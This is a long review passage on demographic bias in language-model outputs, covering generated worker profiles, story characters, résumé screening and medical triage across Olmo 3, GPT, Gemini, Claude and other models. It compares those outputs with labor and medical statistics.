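The first OLMo base model wrote about even fewer women than its corpus contained. Gadhia and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 base model on 84 occupations before choosing their 15, and it gave women a larger share than the BLS figures in nearly all of them. Choosing the 15 partly from those results could have exaggerated the surplus of women, but the results for all 84 show that the choice did not create it.

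The prompts are the simplest explanation. An opening such as "On a typical day, the plumber" doesn't mention gender, while the Olmo 3 prompt mentions it explicitly and asks about the worker's aspirations and challenges. Text on those subjects may often be about women in fields where they are a minority, which would lead a base model to write about women too. This hasn't been tested directly, but the contrasting Qwen results described earlier suggest that changing the task can change the share of women considerably. Both OLMo base models are public, so researchers could run each one on both sets of prompts to see how much of the contrast remains.

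The counting methods also differ. Thaler's team discarded texts that mentioned both men and women, which would have lowered women's share in most jobs. Random labeling errors in the Olmo 3 study can't explain a surplus of women in nearly every occupation, because they would pull every job towards an even split, raising women's share among mechanics but lowering it among nurses.

A newer corpus could mention more women. Ettinger and colleagues took Olmo 3's web text from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, ending in December 2024. But the workforce changes slowly, and the base model's figures for women exceeded those for the 2025 workforce, so more recent text could have this effect only if it overrepresented women. Nobody appears to have checked by repeating the Dolma count on the new corpus.

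#### Text written by other models

Some of the newer web text comes from chatbots, which have overrepresented women in stories since at least 2023. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. The share of pages with text that a model had written or edited rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

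These rates imply a share of roughly 11% when Olmo 3's web text ends. Most of the 104 snapshots are older, so the share in the unfiltered collection was probably much lower. The developers' filters may have raised it. Ettinger and colleagues trained a program to recognize high-quality pages and included chatbot conversations among its examples of good text, so it could easily favor pages that a chatbot wrote. They then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times.

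Before post-training, Olmo 3 was also trained on a second, much smaller batch of text, about 57.5% of which the developers label as synthetic. Most of the synthetic text is mathematics, code, and questions and answers, which contain few life stories. It also includes answers written for training assistants, and the Olmo 3 study's prompt closely resembles a request to an assistant.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) provides the best evidence against this explanation. They collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found the same few names in many of them. "Elara" appeared 1,221 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 1.2 times per million words in the fiction in Olmo 3's original training text. The name should have been more common there if that text had included much chatbot fiction. Model-written text could still have caused the base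 model's surplus, but the difference in prompts seems more likely.

The shift toward women could matter more for later models, if chatbot text is part of their training data. Suppose women are 40% of the people described in some job in human-written text and 70% in chatbot text. If chatbots wrote 11% of the text about that job, women's overall share would be about 43%. If they wrote 24%, it would be about 47%. A base model trained on the mixture would write about more women than one trained on human text alone. The ranking of jobs by share of women would hardly change, because the chatbots' ranking resembles the one in human text.

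### Why counting the example answers does not explain the rise

The further increase in women after the base stage is also hard to explain from the post-training data. Gadhia and colleagues examined about 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers. Female words such as "she" and "mother" outnumbered male words by only 7.7%, making up about 52% of the gendered words. Most of the occupations they checked were associated mainly with men. Imitating such text should not more than double the odds of a woman.

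Their count has two gaps. They labeled the gender associated with each occupation using only the users' requests, not the answers that the model learns to write. They also examined only one set of examples. Ettinger and colleagues explain that this version of Olmo 3 started from a model already trained on example answers containing long chains of reasoning, not directly from the base model. The rise of 2.31 therefore includes the effect of those earlier examples, which the count left out.

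Even a complete count might not predict the result. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 of which contained any of the 11 words most typical of model-written stories, such as "Elias", "Mara" and "lighthouse". Yet 88.3% of the four models' stories contained at least one. If under 4% of the example stories can shape most of the output, a few examples could also shape the characters' gender. The words were more common in the later data, appearing in 3.0% of the stories in the example answers, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those in the final stage. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid the other stories because many of them contain adult content or copyrighted characters.

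Other models wrote much of this data, so Olmo 3 may have inherited their tendencies. Its developers replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For many preference pairs, they used a large Qwen3 model's answer as the better one and a very small Qwen3 model's answer as the worse one. If the large model writes about women more often than the small one, preference training would teach Olmo 3 to do so too, even if nobody had thought about gender.

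In an experiment by Ettinger and colleagues, a model's average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5 when it learned to imitate only the better answers, but rose to 72.9 when it learned to prefer them over the worse ones. Because the difference between the answers matters this much, an audit of the preference data should compare women's share in the better answers with their share in the worse ones.

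Post-training may also strengthen a preference that the base model already has. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites several studies in which preference training greatly reduced the variety of models' output. In the paper's own tests of 20 models with ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average. When so many characters share a few names, women's share can depend heavily on whether those names are female, like Elara and Mara, or male, like Elias.

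Lowering the temperature narrows the output in a similar way, and in the Olmo 3 study it clearly favored women. The published regression implies that the odds of a woman were about two and a half times as high at a temperature of 0.2 as at 1.0, nearly as large a difference as post-training made. So in a model that already favors women, narrowing alone could produce a rise roughly as large as the one after post-training. But the narratives became more varied in wording and content after post-training. Some of that increase may reflect how repetitive the base model's text was. Narrowing should also make the most male jobs even more male, so a better test would be to compare the share of female carpenters at each stage, at a temperature of 1. Narrowing should lower that share, while a general preference for women should raise it.

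### Stories about animals

Post-training does not seem to have given models a general preference for female characters, since male characters far outnumber female ones in their stories about talking animals, which have nothing to do with occupations. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the beginning of a story in which a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit announces that it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store, and asked for up to three more sentences. Across 23,800 stories, 2.2% of the animals were female and 40.6% were male. In the rest, the model used "it" or repeated the animal's name.

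| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

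The last row comes from an earlier survey of 1,327 people, mostly readers of a data journalism site, who completed nearly the same story. They saw only the river version, for which 2.8% of the models' animals were female. People wrote female animals almost five times as often as the models did.

In Chen's study, GPT-4o made most of its workers women, but in this one it made almost none of its animals female. Olmo 3 also wrote few female animals, but mainly because it rarely gave an animal any gender. When it did, the female share was close to that of human writers. More than half of all the female animals were cats, so the familiar associations persisted here too.

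Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have worked on stories about people in various occupations but have not thought about animals. They also suspect that training models to use neutral language can hide a male default without removing it. Both are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm either because it compared only finished assistants, with no base models.

Chen's prompt also required a full name, which usually forces a choice of gender, while an animal in a three-sentence story can remain "it". A fairer comparison would ask for a named bear who works as a baker and a named human baker. If the bear were usually male and the human usually female, the preference for women would be specific to people.

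## Race and gender in a large audit of generated worker profiles

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared the race and gender of invented workers with US labor statistics, while the studies of Olmo 3 and of the ten assistants measured only gender. On average, the four models they tested underrepresented both White and Black workers. Three of the four gave nearly every worker in a typical occupation the same gender.

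### How the audit worked

The researchers chose 41 occupations and four models: GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 from the United States, DeepSeek V3.1 from China and Mistral-medium from France. They used a single fixed prompt to request each profile, such as one of an electrician "in the United States". Each profile had seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. Every request started a new conversation, so a model couldn't balance one profile against the last. The researchers compared the profiles with BLS data for 2023.

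The abstract gives a total of over 1.5 million profiles, but the sample sizes in the method add up to 1,271,000. Three models produced 10,000 profiles for each of the 41 occupations, and DeepSeek produced 1,000. If DeepSeek had also produced 10,000, the total would have been 1,640,000, so the abstract's figure may reflect an earlier plan. The difference hardly affects the findings, since even 1,000 profiles are enough to estimate a share to within about three percentage points.

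Using only one prompt is a more serious limitation. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that different wording might have changed their results, and they cite earlier work in which small changes in wording altered the results.

### A shift and a slope

Like Che's team in their study of LLaDA, the researchers separated a general surplus or shortfall from an exaggeration of the differences between jobs. They fitted a curve for each group:

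ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + β (b − m)

*q* is the group's share of a model's profiles in an occupation, *b* is its share in the BLS data, and *m* is its median BLS share across the 41 occupations. The intercept, α, gives the model's share in the median job. The model tends to show the group too often if that share is above *m* and too rarely if it is below. β determines how quickly the model's share rises as the real share rises. The researchers convert β into a slope, where 1 means that the model's shares differ between jobs as much as the real ones do. A slope above 1 again means that the model exaggerates the differences.

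Suppose that 60% of workers in an invented job, harbor guide, are women. For women, with all four models pooled, *m* is about 0.36, α is −0.85 and β is 13.26. The right-hand side is −0.85 + 13.26 × 0.24, or 2.33, which corresponds to a predicted share of 91%, 31 points above the actual share. The curve predicts 30% for a job with 36% women and 5% for a job with 20% women.

### Which racial groups the models showed too often

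The first column of figures below gives the average gap between the models and the BLS data across all occupations. The other columns give each model's shift for that group in the median job. All figures are in percentage points.

| Group | Average gap | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 | Mistral-medium | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −23.7 | −44.3 | −34.6 | −17.7 |
| Black | −9 | −10.9 | −10.8 | −11.1 | −10.6 |
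| Hispanic | +17 | +4.7 | +6.8 | +12.5 | −0.5 |
| Asian | +12 | −2.8 | +12.6 | −4.1 | −3.7 |

The results for Asian workers show why the shift and the slope need separate numbers. The models overrepresented Asian workers by 12 points on average, yet in the median job three of the four models showed slightly too few. Much of the surplus comes from a few professions with very large gaps. The Asian share of biologists in Mistral's profiles was 87 points above the BLS figure, and the Asian share of librarians in DeepSeek's was 82 points above it.

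Just over half of real housekeepers are Hispanic, but each of the four models made nearly all of its housekeepers Hispanic, exceeding the real share by about 48 points. Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96.0% of its cooks Hispanic.

Black workers are underrepresented by fewer percentage points than White workers, but by much more relative to the group's size. In the median job, about 11% of real workers are Black, and every model lowered that share by about 11 points, so the fitted share is close to zero. GPT-4 still generated Black workers in a few jobs, notably as security guards and bus drivers.

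#### Hispanic workers who count twice

Part of the White shortfall arises because the BLS records Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a Hispanic worker who also reports being White appears in both figures. The models could also assign more than one label, but did so in fewer than 1% of profiles.

Suppose a job has 100 workers, of whom 61 are White and not Hispanic, 18 are Hispanic and White, 11 are Black and 10 are Asian. Official figures would show 79% White and 18% Hispanic, and the four shares would add up to 118%. A model that reproduced this workforce exactly but labeled the 18 workers only "Hispanic" would appear to underrepresent White workers by 18 percentage points.

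The published averages show the same effect. If both sets of shares added up to 100%, the four gaps would sum to zero, but they sum to −11 points. Most of those 11 points probably come from the White figure, which would leave a real White shortfall of about 20 points. The correction matters most for DeepSeek. Its fitted White share in the median job is about 61%, against 79% in the BLS data, and removing Hispanic workers from the baseline could close nearly all of that gap. Gemini's fitted share is 34%, which is far too low for double counting to explain.

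The same problem affects the paper's claim that models almost completely erase mixed-race identity. The appendix explains that the gap mostly comes from Hispanic workers who also report a race, not from people with, for example, one Black and one White parent.

### Neither copying nor simple correction

A model that copied the workforce would show a White majority in most jobs and Black workers at about their real share. One that exaggerated the workforce's skew by always picking the largest group would show even more White workers. Neither would produce a White share 20 or more percentage points below the real one. A simple correction in favor of minorities would lower the White share, but it should also raise the Black share, which instead fell almost to zero.

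A correction followed by concentration could produce both shortfalls. Suppose post-training makes every minority group in the invented job above four times as likely relative to White workers. The weights of 61, 18, 11 and 10 become 61, 72, 44 and 40, so the probabilities are about 28% White, 33% Hispanic, 20% Black and 18% Asian. The Black share nearly doubles, from 11% to 20%. But if the model then always picks the most likely group, every worker is Hispanic. In a laboratory job with more Asian workers, every worker might be Asian. Black workers would appear only in jobs where they were the largest minority, which may be why GPT-4 made some of its security guards and bus drivers Black.

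This explanation doesn't work for Gemini. Its generated workers were spread across racial groups nearly as widely as the real workforce, yet almost none were Black in the median job. Gemini must have given Black workers a low probability in the first place. The audit included no base models, so it can't show whether that low probability came from the training text or from post-training.

Van der Linden and colleagues take the similar errors in models from three countries as a sign of shared structural causes. Overlapping web text in the training data may be one cause. Developers may also have trained their models on other models' answers, as Olmo 3's developers did. The researchers also cannot rule out that all four models react to this particular prompt in the same way.

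### Women, doctors and chefs

Women were modestly overrepresented on average, which fits the rise in female characters that Gadhia and colleagues found during post-training. The surplus was largest among workers such as engineers, software developers and biologists. Men were most overrepresented as truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the generated profiles was the opposite of the majority among real workers. Women replaced men as the majority in 20 of these, and men replaced women in the other seven.

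| Occupation | Women in BLS data | Women in the profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 15% | 78% (Gemini) |
| Software developer | 20% | 85% (Gemini) |
| Chef | 23% | 59% to 100% (all four models) |
| Chemist | 36% | majority in three models |
| Doctor | 46% | majority in three models |

The result for doctors is less striking than the one for chefs. Women are 46% of doctors in the BLS data, so a slight skew toward women is enough to make them the majority. Measured against the AAMC's figure of 38.1% for the same year, the surplus of women would be about eight points larger.

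The general shift for women is harder to establish. In the median job, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek overrepresented women by 7 to 11 points, while Gemini underrepresented them by 7.6 points. Gemini's result is odd because it also reversed the majority in more occupations than any other model. The main regression gives less weight to unusual occupations, which seems to affect the result. In the paper's plain regression, Gemini's fitted share of women is about 37%, close to the BLS figure. The White and Black shortfalls barely change between the two methods.

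The profiles also differed from the labor market in their gender pay gap. In the BLS data, men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same occupation. The median gap was zero in three of the four models' profiles and $750 in Gemini's. All four models still ranked occupations by pay moderately well.

### One typical worker per job

For each occupation, the researchers calculated the share of profiles that had the most common gender. The median across occupations was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini.

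They also used Shannon entropy, a measure of variety:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For gender, H is 0 when everyone in an occupation has the same gender and 1 when the split between two genders is even. Across occupations, H averaged 0.66 in the BLS data, equivalent to a split of about 83 to 17. It averaged 0.15 for Mistral, or about 98 to 2, and 0.45 for Gemini. For race, H would be 2 if four groups were equal in size. It averaged about 1.3 in the BLS data, 1.26 for Gemini and between 0.62 and 0.83 for the other three models.

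Given these figures, the slopes for women, 1.05 to 1.19, could reflect extreme exaggeration even though they are close to 1. The average slope has a ceiling because a share cannot rise above 100%. If the real shares of women ran from 4% to 88%, the most extreme exaggeration possible, an abrupt switch from all men to all women, would give an average slope of only 1 / 0.84, or 1.19.

A request for one profile could mean a typical worker or a random one, though. A person asked to invent a single electrician might reasonably choose a man every time. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest comparing prompts for "a typical" and "a random" engineer, which would show how much of the uniformity comes from treating the request as one for a typical worker.

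The audit also treats race and gender separately because the labor statistics it used do not combine them. If half of the engineers a model generates are women and a quarter are Asian, Asian women could make up anywhere from none to a quarter of the total. A model could therefore match the official shares for both race and gender without generating a single profile of an Asian man.

### Describing the shares but not following them

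A model can give uniform output even when it has information about variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 attempts. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B, so it was evidently using the figures. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

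A higher temperature would not solve the problem. On some of these tasks, the raw score of GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than 14 units above that of the second most likely. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Temperature divides the gap, so it would have to be about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2.

Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo 2 through its training. They measured the distance between the requested and actual shares, using the same formula as the stereotype score in the Dolma study. For example, if the requested split is 70/30 and the model produces 100/0, the score is 0.30.

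| OLMo 2 version | Average distance from the requested shares |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After example answers | 0.321 |
| After preferences | 0.411 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

The base model did not reliably give random answers either, but each stage made the problem worse. Extra training in itself does not seem to be the cause. A Qwen base model did about as well after further training on code as before (0.168, compared with 0.203), while the version trained to follow instructions did much worse (0.540).

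These tasks involved letters and numbers, but the researchers found a similar pattern in opinion surveys. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of people, including their race, sex, age and party, and asked it to answer as each person would. When they repeated the same question for the same person 50 times, the answer never changed in 57% of cases. Asking the model directly how the public had answered cut the average error from 0.46 to 0.22.

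The worker profiles may have the same cause, but the audit did not measure the models' estimates of what share of chefs or biologists are women or Asian. Those estimates would be easy to collect and compare with the profiles. If a model estimated that about a quarter of chefs are women but generated only female chefs, the problem would lie in how it turns estimates into profiles, whereas an estimate that nearly all chefs are women would itself be the problem.

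### The lighthouse keeper

Models also tend to give the same few answers when the prompt doesn't specify a job. Hamilton and Mimno, at Cornell University, sent each of five simple requests, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times to each of four small current models. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories and "keeper" in 48.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

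This job is uncommon in both the workforce and recent novels. "Lighthouse" appeared about 3,000 times per million words in the models' stories, compared with 5.5 times per million in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels. For "clockmaker", also frequent in the models' stories, the rates were 108 and 0.1.

The models varied less in the setting than in the person they wrote about. The most common name was Elias for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Mara for GPT-5.4-Mini and Elara for the Olmo model. Claude rarely used any of these names but mentioned lighthouses more often than the other models. An audit that names the job in its prompt would miss this pattern, because it measures who does each job and not which jobs the model writes about.

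Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested 20 models and showed that they could produce other names. Banning the most common names shifted much of the repetition to different ones, just as GPT-4o usually picked 37 in the random-number test once Jang's team had ruled out 42. Another procedure worked far better, cutting repetition by 89% on average. The model first wrote a story with blanks for the names, then listed several sets of names with a probability for each, and a program picked one set at random according to those probabilities. This supports the idea that the models can list a wide range of options even when they keep choosing the same one.

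### Newer models

The companies have since retired some of the model versions in the audit, so nobody can repeat the whole audit exactly. Later studies used newer models but different methods. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) covered 12 models and allowed for non-binary workers, who made up at most 3.38% of any model's nurses. Participants who compared charts of 10,000 personas from each of two models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, consistently judged GPT-5 mini to be more biased. Their concerns included the concentration of men in technical jobs and women in caring and creative ones.

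*Who Should Be Generated?*, a more recent audit by Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), collected 51,840 outputs from six models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, covering six roles in 12 places. When the researchers asked each model for an American chief executive 30 times, between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women, compared with 33.0% in the BLS data. Even with only 30 answers per model, the lowest result is too far above 33% to be chance. Newer models therefore also overrepresent women in a male-dominated job.

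Zheng and colleagues argue that workforce figures are the right standard only if there is a reason for fictional characters to match the workforce. For race, religion and sexual orientation, they instead compared the characters with each country's population, on a scale from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. The models scored between 0.508 and 0.606. A model that always chose the same category would score about 0.55 if that category covered a quarter of the population, so scores in this range could result from models choosing a few categories most of the time. But the score combines all three characteristics, so it can't be used to tell whether newer models still leave out Black workers.

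## Résumés and medical triage: when inherited patterns affect people

The same associations matter more when a model scores a job application or advises a patient how soon to see a doctor than when it chooses the sex of an invented carpenter. In hiring tests, models have favored women in some tasks and men in others. In a triage test from June 2026, three models sent young women to emergency care less often than young men with identical symptoms. The errors in the two settings can also have different causes. A model may have learned something false from its training text, or it may misapply something true.

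### Women's ages online and in the workforce

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared the ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. For the largest set, they searched Google for thousands of social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbor", and paid people to judge the sex and age group of each face. The women looked younger on average. Because guessing ages from faces is subjective, they also used dated photographs of celebrities with known birthdays. Women were again younger on average, by 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia.

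US census data show no clear difference in age between working women and men. In sales, production and service jobs, women were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, yet Google's pictures showed the men as older. The comparison covers only five broad industries because the census has no figures on age by sex for single occupations. An industry average could hide a real age gap in one occupation, and medicine probably has one. Women are a larger share of residents than of all US doctors, so female doctors are likely to be younger than male doctors. Pictures of young female doctors may therefore be fairly accurate, even if the pattern is false for the workforce as a whole.

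For text, the researchers gave each category a gender score and an age score based on the word representations inside GPT-2 Large, an early base model. Categories that scored as more male also scored as older, with a correlation of 0.87, and eight other models showed similar patterns. Among real occupations, women's share and the workers' median age are essentially uncorrelated. This finding differs slightly from the one about pictures because it shows that male jobs seem older in the text, not that women seem younger than men in the same job.

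### Résumés that ChatGPT wrote and then scored

To see whether ChatGPT had picked up the same pattern, Guilbeault's team had it write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024, using GPT-4o mini. Each request included one of 32 names, half of them female, which the researchers matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less experience. Résumés written without a name fell in between, so female names lowered the age and male names raised it.

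ChatGPT then scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. Older men received the highest scores, but young women outscored young men. The extra benefit of age for men was about 0.04 points a year, or a little over one point across 30 years. This difference is small, but it could change an applicant's rank when many scores are close together.

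The scores also can't show how ChatGPT would treat a man and a woman with the same résumé, because it had already given the men more experience. Testing that would require identical résumés with different names.

### Tests in which models favor women

Economists have long sent employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted this method to language models, using about 6,000 real US job postings. Each model was given one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The gender test covered 13 models, with 48,048 pairs of applicants per model.

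GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes for men 1.92 percentage points more often than for women. Ten of the twelve later models favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favored names common among White Americans by 2.12 points, while the later models favored names common among Black Americans or showed no significant preference.

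Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training caused the reversal. This fits the rise in female characters during Olmo 3's post-training, but their study had only one model from 2023 and no base models, so new training text could also have caused it. The gaps are much smaller than those in stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the man and the woman the same answer in about 95% of pairs.

The preference for women also appears with Japanese résumés. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 résumés in Japanese, each under 12 male and 12 female names. On a ten-point scale, résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the gap was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference. The test was not fully Japanese, because the researchers had used Claude to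 convert existing Western-style résumés into the Japanese format.

### Why hiring tests disagree

Whether a model favors men or women when judging résumés can depend on what it is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, three separate questions about the same résumés: how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire them, and how much pay to offer. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women and usually rated them as more qualified, but five of the seven offered them less pay. Averaged across industries, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar.

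Newer work also found that models estimate higher salaries for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) prepared male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions received a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

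The male and female versions of each résumé had identical work histories but differed in name, title, pronouns and how they described the applicant. The man might be a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager". The researchers varied these descriptions separately on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A study that changes only the name would therefore find a smaller gap than one that also changes the description.

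The form of the answer can have an even larger effect. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) showed six models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview for each job. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time and Gemma 87.3%. Most models favored men, especially for better-paid jobs.

A forced choice can turn a slight preference into an extreme result. With greedy decoding, a model that gives "Ms. X" a 52% probability for every job would choose her every time. If the model assessed each candidate separately, as in the American test, it could answer yes for both, and the same slight preference would rarely show. The Indian test also included no résumés, so the model had little information beyond the job and the candidates' sex.

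Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for exactly half the jobs. The models still tended to choose women for some occupations and men for others, in a stereotyped pattern that also remained in the models' stories after post-training. To even out the occupations, between 21% and 38% of the chosen women would have had to switch occupations, depending on the model.

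Even the same model can favor men in one study and women in another. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men in the test with American job postings, but Hoffstedde and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 favored women in healthcare, finance and construction. The two studies used different résumés and prompts, and possibly different versions of the model. A claim that a model is biased for or against women is incomplete unless it names the task.

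### Patients invented by reasoning models

Extended reasoning might let a model detect a stereotype. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 18 medical conditions. Each model received ten prompts per condition, 100 times each, and together they produced 36,000 descriptions of American patients. The study compared these patients with published figures on who has each condition.

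The table gives the median gap across the 18 conditions in percentage points, with the range in parentheses. A positive number means the model showed the group too often.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
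| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

At least one racial group's share was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and in 16 for DeepSeek-R1. For gender, the gap exceeded 20 points in 10 conditions for o3-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models showed far too many Black patients with sarcoidosis, lupus, pre-eclampsia and high blood pressure, conditions that doctors stereotypically associate with Black people. They also exaggerated the share of whichever sex is the majority for a condition.

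In the worker profiles described earlier, models left out Black people almost entirely. Both results could come from models describing a typical case instead of drawing one at random, as Docking's team also suggests. If so, the outcome depends on whom the training text presents as typical.

Reasoning did not appear to help. In earlier published work, GPT-4 had gaps of more than 20 points in 12 of the 18 conditions for both race and gender, and its median excess of Black patients was only 15 points. Docking and colleagues read a sample of 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts and found that it chose patients by noting that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without giving figures. Reasoning may therefore have strengthened the stereotype by bringing it up. But GPT-4 differs from these models in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

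A better comparison tests one model on the same cases with and without reasoning. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) did this for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They took emergency cases from a Boston hospital's records and made 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. Five models rated each case on the five-level scale that American emergency departments use.

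Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered all five models' agreement with the hospital's ratings. In four of them, changing the patient's sex also changed the rating more often. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of pairs with different ratings rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. Many of the extra changes offset each other, but the net disadvantage to women roughly doubled, from about four percentage points to nine. The fifth model, Gemini 3 Flash, put 93% of patients in the most urgent category, which left little room for any difference. Asking a model to think step by step differs from training it to reason, but both studies give reason to doubt that reasoning alone removes stereotypes.

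### The same symptoms, different urgency

In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same description of a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, changing only the patient's age and sex. Each model responded 30 times to each of seven versions of the patient, for 630 answers in total, and recommended the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. The table shows how often each model chose the emergency room.

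| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

At 25, the gap is too large to be chance for Claude and GPT-5.4-mini. It is less certain for Gemini, where the count was seven of 30 men and none of 30 women. Average severity ratings stayed between 7 and 9 out of 10 for every patient, so the models did not rate the women as much less ill. Many of the recommendations for an appointment specified a prompt or urgent one, so the simple categories may overstate the difference.

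Wong traces the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), raised pressure inside the skull without a known cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. In Wong's account, the model uses the patient's age and sex to choose a diagnosis, and the diagnosis then determines the urgency. For a young woman, it chooses IIH, which doctors usually manage through outpatient appointments. For a man, it gives more weight to the possibility of a tumor and sends him to the emergency room. The gap disappears at 65, when IIH is rare, as this explanation predicts.

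The recorded diagnoses only partly support this account, because neither an IIH diagnosis nor the mention of a mass is enough to predict the recommendation in every model. Claude named IIH for every 25-year-old of either sex. For the men, it also listed a possible mass in 29 of 30 answers and recommended the emergency room in 29. But it named IIH for 26 of the 30 women aged 38 and recommended the emergency room for all 30. Gemini mentioned a mass for 26 of the 30 women aged 25 and recommended the emergency room for none of them.

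Wong did not vary the diagnosis independently of the patient's sex, so the mechanism remains a plausible interpretation. The required answer format may have contributed to the gap because it listed the diagnosis before the recommended action. A model answering in that order would already have written a diagnosis that could influence its recommendation. Asking for the action first would be a simple way to test this.

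Other emergency cases do not show the same pattern. In Young and Matthews' study, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man, and for chest pain the imbalance was 91 cases to 10. Gemini 3 Flash showed a weaker imbalance in the same direction, two models were close to even, and one slightly disadvantaged men. Gemini's imbalance was concentrated among patients over 65 and absent among those under 45, the reverse of Wong's result. These findings suggest that the models do not apply a general rule that young women can wait, and that the gap depends on the symptoms, as it would if a particular diagnosis caused it.

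### False patterns and misused base rates

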